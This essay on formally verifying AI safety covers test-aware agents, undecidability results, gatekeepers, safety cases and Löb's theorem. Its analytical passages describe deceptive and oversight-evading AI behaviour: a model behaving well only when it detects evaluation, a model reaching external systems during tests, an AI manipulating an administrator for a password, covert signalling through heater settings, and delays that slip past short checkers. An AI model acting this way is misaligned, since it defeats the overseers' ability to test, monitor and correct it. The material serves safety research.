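The need for a world model may be a bigger obstacle than size. The properties in these competitions mostly relate a network's input to its output. Whether an agent seeks power depends on what happens in the world over thousands of outputs, so even a complete analysis of the network would not be enough to settle it. Some tools analyse a network together with the machine it controls, such as a car that has to keep a safe distance. For a car, the world model can be a few equations of motion, but nobody has such equations for an agent that runs a company's accounts.

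### Two systems that pass the same tests

Developers can test a network of any size, but two very different systems may pass the same tests. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem about this with three assumptions:

- Evaluators observe a system in only a finite set of situations.
- Systems can respond to signals that carry some information about whether they are in a test.
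- Two possible systems behave identically in all the tested situations but differently elsewhere.

Therefore, no test in those situations can distinguish the two systems. The probability of any test record depends on what the evaluators do, which signals appear, and how the system responds in the tested situations. All of these are the same for both systems, so both are equally likely to produce any given record.

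Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with an agent that has to reach a goal without falling into lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge across the lava in all 1,000 test layouts, but in only half the layouts in real use. One possible agent always avoids the lava. Another has the goal of saving steps. It takes the safe path when it detects guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Both pass every test. If the tests were a fair sample of real use, 1,000 clean runs would be good evidence that the failure rate was below about 0.3%. But the second agent takes the shortcut about half the time in real use.

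He also trained Llama-3.2-3B to behave this way. The model complied perfectly when there were explicit signs of an evaluation, but it behaved differently when the same intention was only implicit. Because he built the model for this purpose, it is evidence that ordinary training methods can produce such a system, but not that they often do.

The theorem's third assumption is close to being its conclusion, and Santos-Grueiro presents the result as conditional rather than as a universal impossibility. Two systems could differ outside the tests by accident, even if neither could recognise a test. A system that does recognise tests is more worrying because it may behave differently specifically when it is not being tested. How often training produces such systems is an empirical question, like the question of which training-compatible goal an agent learns in Krakovna and Kramar's model.

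Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit that evaluators could use. Let V be the largest possible difference between the probability that a system does something in a test and the probability that it does so in real use. Let I measure how much the available signals reveal about which of the two it is in. Then

V ≤ √(2I)

Suppose tests and real tasks are equally common. If the only signal is a cue that appears in 51% of tests and 49% of real tasks, I is about 0.0002 and V is at most 0.02. If the signal is instead the guardrails, which appear in every test and half of real tasks, I is about 0.22 and V is at most 0.66.

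Evaluators therefore gain a lot by making tests resemble real use. But a real opportunity can itself reveal to a system that it is not being tested. No laboratory will let a system take control of a national power grid as a test, so a system that waited for an opportunity too large to fake would pass every test. Even a V of 0.02 allows a catastrophe in one real task out of 50.

Santos-Grueiro concludes that evaluators need evidence from inside the system as well as from its behaviour. Researchers who study the internal workings of networks may supply some of this evidence, but showing that a particular internal feature reflects robust alignment, and not just a habit that works in tests, remains an open problem.

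### Doing without the network, or checking its work

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful programs people finally deploy will generally be ordinary code rather than neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify. Neural networks would be used to discover knowledge and algorithms, which AI would then turn into code with a proof attached. People would keep control of the specification, and AI would help them make it complete.

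*Formal Verification is Overrated* supports verified software but questions whether it could compete with generally capable AI. Neural networks can do many things that nobody knows how to write as readable code. An AI able to extract all that knowledge and rewrite it as code might already be as dangerous as the systems the proofs were supposed to control.

Another possibility is to leave the network as it is and check what it proposes. An AI that manages a power grid could submit each change with a proof that the change won't overload any line, and a simple program could check the proof before the change takes effect.

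Such a proof doesn't depend on the network's goals, so goal misgeneralisation and hidden responses to tests can't invalidate it. The guarantee then depends entirely on the world model and the specification. The method is therefore much better suited to a power grid, for which engineers have good equations, than to an assistant that writes emails to people it might manipulate.

### The machine and the people in charge of it

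Many proofs about neural networks rely on exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, which exceeds a limit of 0.3 that the exact sum would satisfy.

The 2026 competition changed its rules to deal with this problem. If one tool reports a proof of a property and another reports a counterexample, Ladner and colleagues run the network on the counterexample. The counterexample counts against the proof only if the network's output violates the property exactly. A near miss of up to 0.0001 earns points for the tool that found it but does not overturn the other tool's proof. When the output is extremely close to the limit, the verdict can still depend on numerical details of how the computer runs the network.

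An attacker can also make hardware malfunction. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses one row of memory so rapidly that bits change in a neighbouring row, which it may have no permission to alter. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. Drawing on Tegmark and Omohundro, they propose extending proofs down to the chips and sensors, and building devices that detect tampering and erase their secret keys.

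A proof about a chip's design applies to a particular chip only if the factory followed the design. A buyer can hardly check billions of transistors, and someone who uses an AI system over the internet can't see the machine. The chip could sign a statement about which code it was running, but the user would have to trust the chip's maker and whoever held the signing keys. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan also needs global standards for powerful hardware, since a single factory that sold unrestricted chips could give a hostile system somewhere to run.

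People can compromise a security system even when it works perfectly. An AI that talks an administrator into revealing a password can log in without violating the specification, because its credentials are valid. A lock can also meet every formal requirement while its code is easy to guess. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000.

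Staff also have to set up the system as the proof assumes. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its sandboxes, network access and permissions after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal hacking tests. A proof that the model could not reach them would have had to assume that these settings were correct.

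### If proofs cost nothing

Proofs used to take an enormous amount of work, but AI is making them easier to produce. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a system that proved 56.5% of the theorems in a formal library in 2020 and another that reached 82.6% in 2022. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented hundreds of papers by an unreleased model, many of them with machine-checked proofs.

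If a machine could instantly prove any provable statement, developers could verify far more code, use more detailed world models, and get a new proof each time they changed a system. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help with specifications too, by suggesting new ones, criticising existing ones and finding cases where two candidates give different results.

Even a proof that took no effort to produce wouldn't establish that its assumptions were true. For the first warehouse, the machine could prove that every optimal robot turns itself off if its discount factor is below 1/r, where r is the reward for a minute in the depot. The owner would still have to measure r to know whether that condition holds in her warehouse.

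Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training an AI only on mathematics and computer science, and letting it do nothing except add theorems to a library. It would know little about the outside world and have little chance to seek power there. This seems a sensible way to get proofs from a system that nobody fully trusts, but an AI that knows so little about the world can't judge whether a world model is accurate.

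### Safety cases

The owner therefore needs an argument for the assumptions as well as a proof. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Developers in safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and OpenAI called for them in September 2026.

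A safety case can include a proof, but it also has to support the proof's premises with evidence. For the warehouse robot, it might look like this:

| Claim | Support | Owner's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| An optimal robot with a discount factor below 1/r turns itself off | Proof | Almost 100% |
| The model matches the warehouse, including the value of r | Measurements | 99% |
| The trained robot follows such a policy | Tests and analysis of the network | 95% |
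| The switch cuts the power | Inspection | 99% |

The last three claims have a 1%, 5% and 1% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is at most 7%. The owner can therefore be about 93% confident that the robot will turn itself off. Better evidence about the trained robot could raise this figure, but a better proof would hardly change it.

A proof remains valid if the warehouse changes, but the safety case may no longer hold. The owner has to revise the safety case if she moves the depot, retrains the robot or discovers that the robot can recognise tests.

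Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a positive safety case with quantifiable guarantees, which may rest on theory, experiments or both. The dispute is therefore largely about how much of the argument a proof can supply and how strong the rest has to be. For a warehouse robot, 93% confidence might be enough, but few people would accept it for a system that could disempower humanity.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, holds that partial safety does not exist when the possible harm is existential. He accepts that people can fully verify a small, fixed program that plays noughts and crosses. For a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, he thinks they can at best hope for safer AI, not completely safe AI.

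Yampolskiy also objects that researchers work on controlling such systems without any proof that control is possible even in principle. But the lack of a proof doesn't make control impossible. He quotes a warning from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that anyone who calls safe AI impossible is making a claim about every possible design, which a single counterexample would refute.

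## What logic itself rules out

Some claims that safe AI is impossible rest on theorems about what computer programs can do. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Several papers infer from this that no method can check every AI system for safety. The inference is valid, but critics of provable safety sometimes go further and conclude that nobody can prove any capable system safe.

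### The halting problem

A program that adds two numbers stops, or *halts*, when it has the answer. A program that counts upwards until it finds a number that is both even and odd runs forever. The *halting problem* is to determine, given any program and its input, whether the program will halt. Running the program doesn't always give the answer, because a program that is still running after a year may still halt later.

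Suppose a program, Predict, can always tell correctly whether a program halts on a given input. We can then write another program, Contrary, which takes any program's code and uses Predict to check whether that program halts when its input is its own code. Contrary runs forever if Predict answers "halts" and halts if Predict answers "runs forever". When we give Contrary its own code, Predict's answer is wrong either way, so Predict cannot exist.

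A yes-or-no question is *undecidable* if no algorithm answers it correctly for every input. Henry Gordon Rice showed in 1953 that the halting problem is one of many such questions. By *Rice's theorem*, whether a program has a given property is undecidable if the property concerns what programs do, rather than how they are written, and some programs have it while others don't. For example, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever print the word "hello". An algorithm can decide whether a program is shorter than 100 lines, because length is a property of how the program is written.

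### A program that does harm when another stops

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply this result to AI. They argue that containing a superintelligence would require a function Harm(R, D) that decides whether a program R will harm people when given data D about the world. A control system would block R if the answer was yes and otherwise let it run.

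They then describe a program called HaltHarm, which takes any program T and an input I, and does two things:

1. Run T on I.
2. Harm people.

The first step harms nobody, because T has no access to the outside world. HaltHarm reaches the second step only if T halts, so Harm would return yes for HaltHarm exactly when T halts. Harm would then solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

The argument would work equally well if the second step were harmless, such as printing a soup recipe. It would also still hold if everyone agreed on a perfect definition of harm.

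Nayebi uses the same method for corrigibility. He describes an agent that takes a forbidden action if some program P halts, and otherwise does nothing. An algorithm that could decide whether any given agent will ever violate corrigibility would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm can exist. His argument concerns agents that an attacker has rewritten, rather than his own design, whose safety terms pass to any agents it creates. He also argues that even overseers with a device that solved the halting problem could not predict every agent that had the same device.

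### What watching can confirm

"Undecidable" can mean that a checker fails in one direction or in both. The preprint *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) separates these cases. In its setup, an AI writes programs, and a gatekeeper reads each one and decides whether to run it. The gatekeeper may permit or forbid a program only on finite evidence that a machine can check.

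| Rule for programs | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets you receive | No | No |
| Eventually answer every customer | No | No |

If a program opens the safe at step 500, a record of its first 500 steps proves the violation. If a program keeps running, no record of its steps so far can prove that it will never open the safe, because it might do so at the next step. A mathematical proof can show that some of these programs are safe, but the halting argument shows that no sound set of proof rules can do this for every safe program. The rule that every customer eventually gets an answer is even harder to check, because a customer without an answer may only have to wait longer, and an answer to one customer is no evidence that the next will get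 one.

Pérez-Acle proves that evidence can confirm that a requirement about visible behaviour has been met only if some finite record of that behaviour would settle it. He therefore recommends requiring visible acts where possible, such as publishing a signed statement before taking an action. But much of what people want from a safe AI is that it never does certain things, and no finite record can confirm that.

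One of his examples uses Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 8 is 3 + 5. The program checks these numbers in order and opens the safe if it finds one that is not such a sum. The program is therefore safe if and only if the conjecture is true. Mathematicians have found no exception up to 4 × 10¹⁸, but they have no proof.

Pérez-Acle ran this program for a million steps. It checked every even number up to 2,000,004 and left the safe closed. As a control, he wrote a program that opens the safe if it finds a square number of at least one million, and the same test caught it doing so at step 1,001. Watching the first program for long enough will show it opening the safe if Goldbach's conjecture is false. No amount of watching can show that it never will, but a proof of the conjecture would.

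### Checking against a deadline

A time limit makes all three rules decidable, provided the rule about customers covers only a fixed number of customers. If every program has to finish within a million steps, the gatekeeper can run each one for that long in a sealed environment and see what it does.

Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is right about every program must use roughly the whole time limit on some of them. A program can run the checker on its own code, then open the safe if the checker permits it and do nothing if the checker forbids it. If the checker takes 1,000 steps, the program still has plenty of time to do the opposite of what the checker predicted. Pérez-Acle wrote a program like this for each of eight checkers, and only the checker that ran programs for the full time limit judged its program correctly.

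He generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, to see how ordinary programs behave. About 1.6% were unsafe. Among unsafe programs of 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test missed 2.9%, and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. In the whole sample, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs and a 128-step test missed none.

For the rule about secrets, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on program length, no matter how long the test ran. The rejected programs published the same endless report for both secrets, but at different speeds, so the two reports never matched when the test ended.

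The simulations suggest that programs rarely defeat a checker by accident. They are weak evidence about real software, which people write for a purpose and which may wait months for a particular date, or about an AI trying to get past the gatekeeper, which has a reason to write the rare program that the test misses. If the test is short, the AI only has to add a delay.

Nayebi also recommends a limited horizon. He claims that a randomised algorithm can efficiently check whether an agent violates corrigibility within a fixed number of steps, and that the check can keep the agent's code private. His definition of safety requires the probability of a violation to be exactly zero, which sample runs alone cannot establish. An agent that misbehaves only when it draws one particular 40-digit random number would pass any feasible number of runs. An agent that will misbehave at the first step after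 the horizon also passes, which is correct because the check covers only the steps up to the horizon.

### One program is not every program

These theorems show that every checker fails on some program, but that program can differ from one checker to the next. No single yes-or-no question is undecidable. The Goldbach program, for example, is either safe or unsafe, so either a program that just prints "safe" or one that just prints "unsafe" gives the right answer. We don't know which, but that is a gap in our knowledge of mathematics, not a limit on what computers can do.

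A designer can also choose which program to write. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but some statements, such as Pythagoras' theorem, can be proved.

Suppose an AI controls the heating in a greenhouse, and the heater has ten permitted settings. The AI can be any program at all, even one that nobody understands. The designer puts it inside a simple wrapper:

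1. Run the AI for at most one second.
2. If it has produced one of the ten permitted settings, send that setting to the heater.
3. Otherwise, send setting 1.

The wrapper sends something to the heater only in steps 2 and 3, and in both cases it sends a permitted setting, so every output is on the list. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether all its outputs are on the list, but this proof covers infinitely many programs, one for each AI that could go inside the wrapper.

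The proof establishes very little about safety. The AI could leave the heater at setting 10 all summer and kill the plants. If someone outside can see the settings, the AI could also use them to send coded messages. With ten settings to choose from, each choice carries about 3.3 bits, so 78 choices are enough to reveal a 256-bit secret key. To rule this out, the designer would have to restrict sequences of settings as well as individual ones.

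### Filters, lists and machines that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose a filter of this kind for AI in general. A judge function checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. This works only if the AI always produces an output to check, so Melo and colleagues want designers to build machines that always halt.

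A neural network of fixed size does a fixed number of calculations and then stops. An agent that calls the network repeatedly may never stop, but designers can add a counter that forces it into a final state after a set number of steps. They could then, in principle, check everything the agent might do. An input of L bits has 2ᴸ possible values, which is far too many to check even for a short paragraph of text. Melo and colleagues therefore want tight limits, with perhaps 32 final states, so that human experts can examine each one.

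Melo and colleagues also suggest building large systems from proven parts, with operations that preserve the proven property. This is easy for halting, because two programs that halt will still halt when run one after the other. It is harder for harmlessness. One program might copy a password into a private file, and another might publish whatever is in that file. Each could be harmless alone, but together they would leak the password. An agent that halts after a minute may also have started another program that keeps running. Melo and colleagues accept that a machine that always halts may still be misaligned, and claim only that halting makes it possible in principle to find out whether it is.

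Pérez-Acle suggests that the gatekeeper should not try to judge every program. Let P be the set of permitted programs, and O the ones that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. It needs a set A, the *admission set*, such that

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

The gatekeeper must admit every program in the set O and no program outside P, the set of permitted programs. It may reject permitted programs that are not in O. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating-system kernel, works this way, admitting only the programs it can prove safe. A gatekeeper that always reaches a decision can do this job if and only if some decidable set contains all of O and lies within P. If the gatekeeper may keep some programs waiting forever, it only needs to be able to eventually confirm the members of such a set.

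An admission set excludes some safe programs. In an exhaustive study of tiny machines, Pérez-Acle used a very simple set that admitted only machines with no way of opening the safe. It included 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five, though a more sophisticated set would include more.

The option of rejecting safe programs also weakens one of Alfonseca and colleagues' conclusions. They argue that even in the best case, people must accept a small rate of error when deciding whether a machine is harmful. But a gatekeeper that rejects every program it can't prove safe never has to admit a harmful one. Its only errors are rejections of safe programs, and losing the use of those programs is a safety tax.

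### Agents that can run any program

Critics can reply that a superintelligence would never be among the programs that can be formally verified. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it must be able to simulate any program, with data that could be as complex as the state of the world. Formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but they think that a machine able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not work under such restrictions.

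CSER answers that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could work through any program by hand, but people choose calculations that help with what they are doing. Nayebi lists restricting the class of agents as one way to avoid the theorem. He thinks people are unlikely to do it, which is a prediction about people and markets that a theorem can't prove or disprove.

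Many AI agents already write and run code, so the critics' assumption is realistic. But a system that runs arbitrary programs can still have proven properties. An operating-system kernel such as seL4 has to run whatever programs its users install, and its developers proved properties of the kernel without proving anything about those programs. The greenhouse wrapper likewise contains an arbitrary program.

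Alfonseca and colleagues' proof also needs the superintelligence to have at least one operation that harms people. If an agent runs its programs in an environment without such an operation, HaltHarm cannot carry out its second step. Designers may be able to exclude harmful operations from a greenhouse heater's environment. But almost any email might be harmful in some situation, so the designers of an agent that sends emails would need a world model to determine which operations to remove.

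### The argument from complexity

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) argues that there are limits to verifying even a single decision by an AI. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because the tosses have no pattern that would let a much shorter program print them.

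Hasan encodes an AI's input, its output and the policy it must obey as one string, x. He proves that no sound formal system can prove any statement of the form "x complies with the policy, and the complexity of x is greater than n" once n exceeds a limit that depends on the system.

Suppose a system could prove, for some string x, that every program that prints x is longer than 1,000,000 bits. We could write a program that searches through the system's proofs until it finds a proof of this kind, then prints the string in it. If describing the system takes 50,000 bits, the whole program might take about 50,100. It would then print a string that was proved to need more than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

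This proof is correct and adapts a theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Hasan then concludes that no formal verifier can certify all the compliant cases above any given level of complexity. That doesn't follow, because the theorem covers a combined claim, and the part about complexity may be the only part the system can't prove.

Suppose the policy is that a car must not exceed 30 miles per hour, and each record contains a camera image and the speed the AI chose. The image may have millions of unpredictable pixels, so the record can be as complex as we like. A verifier only has to read the speed, so it can certify every compliant record, even though it can't prove that the most complex ones are complex. This policy also meets Hasan's assumption that a large enough share of all possible records comply.

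Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof of compliance to each decision. The proposal is sensible, but his conclusion, if true, would undermine it, because an AI can't attach a proof that doesn't exist in the formal system it uses.

### Proving that a successor is trustworthy

Another of Pérez-Acle's programs is a better example of what a formal system cannot prove. It searches a rulebook for a certificate of its own safety and opens the vault only if it finds one. If the rulebook certifies only safe programs, the search never succeeds, because finding a certificate would make the program unsafe. The program is therefore safe, but the rulebook cannot certify it. Our proof of its safety assumes that the rulebook is sound, so the proof cannot be carried out within the rulebook unless the rulebook's soundness can be proved there too.

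*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) informally describes Löb's theorem as the result that a consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove its own soundness. More exactly, let T be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and S any statement. If T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T proves S.

The proof uses a statement L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then S". Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves that it proves L, and together these results give a proof of S. By the theorem's assumption, S is then true. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves that if T proves L, then S. This is equivalent to L, so T proves L. T then also proves that it proves L, and so it proves S.

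This creates a problem for an AI that carries out a plan only after proving in T that the plan is safe. Suppose it wants to hand its work to a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't check the successor's plans in advance because it doesn't know what they will be, so it needs the general principle that any plan T proves safe is safe. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this for a particular plan only if it can already prove that plan safe. The AI therefore can't approve its successor, or its own future decisions, on these grounds.

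Goal preservation gives an agent a reason to ensure that its successors share its goals, but Löb's theorem limits how far it can prove that they will act on those goals safely. An AI could therefore have a control problem of its own. Yampolskiy quotes the economist Joshua Gans, who suggests that an AI may face one if it switches on a more powerful AI.

Researchers at MIRI call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle and have looked for ways around it. One is to give the successor a weaker formal system. If T₁ consists of T₀ and the assumption that T₀ is sound, an AI that uses T₁ can trust a successor that uses T₀. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. An AI that starts with T₁₀ can therefore hand over to a successor ten times, but each successor can prove less than the one before, and the last, which uses T₀, cannot approve another.

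Another approach replaces proof with probability. A system might then trust its successor's judgements to within a small margin of error. A guarantee would require keeping those errors from adding up over many generations.

The obstacle also disappears if safety doesn't depend on the successor's proofs. An AI that runs the greenhouse can show that any successor inside the wrapper will send only permitted settings, since this is true of every program inside the wrapper. But this approach works only for properties that a simple mechanism can enforce.

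People verifying an AI have an advantage over an AI verifying its equal, because they can use a stronger formal system than the AI does. But they have to trust that system without a proof, as mathematicians already do. Löb's theorem has little direct bearing on today's trained systems, which act without waiting for proofs. Such a system could hand over control to a successor because it had done well in tests, and could be wrong to do so.

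### Yampolskiy's broader claim

Yampolskiy claims that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. In a part of his argument that does not involve computation, he imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. The car might stop at once in the middle of the motorway, pull over at the first safe place, or drive to a rest stop because it guesses that she needs a toilet. It might also ignore her wishes and take her to a gym because exercise would do her good. Her mistakes can hurt her more as the car becomes more obedient, but she loses control as it relies more on its own judgement. Yampolskiy concludes that people can't have both control and safety.

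This is a good argument against expecting both complete obedience and complete safety. But it applies to any tool that people can misuse, and it doesn't rule out a compromise. A car could obey every order except those that would make it stop in moving traffic. The passenger would lose a little control and avoid one kind of accident.

Yampolskiy also reproduces another writer's argument that nobody can keep every AI in the world safe. Someone could take an AI that has been proven safe, remove its safeguards and distribute the altered version, or build a dangerous AI from scratch. A proof about one system cannot prevent this. Tegmark and Omohundro try to prevent it with a plan for chips that run only proven programs.

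In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy are more cautious about how much Yampolskiy has proved. Their table of impossibility results lists the uncontrollability of AI as proven, but not rigorously, and only "under degenerate conditions". They also conclude that results such as Turing's and Löb's rule out 100% guarantees of security. The greenhouse wrapper is a counterexample if security means only that every output is on a list, but nobody has a counterexample in which a self-improving superintelligence is guaranteed to meet a specification that covers everything people need to be safe from.
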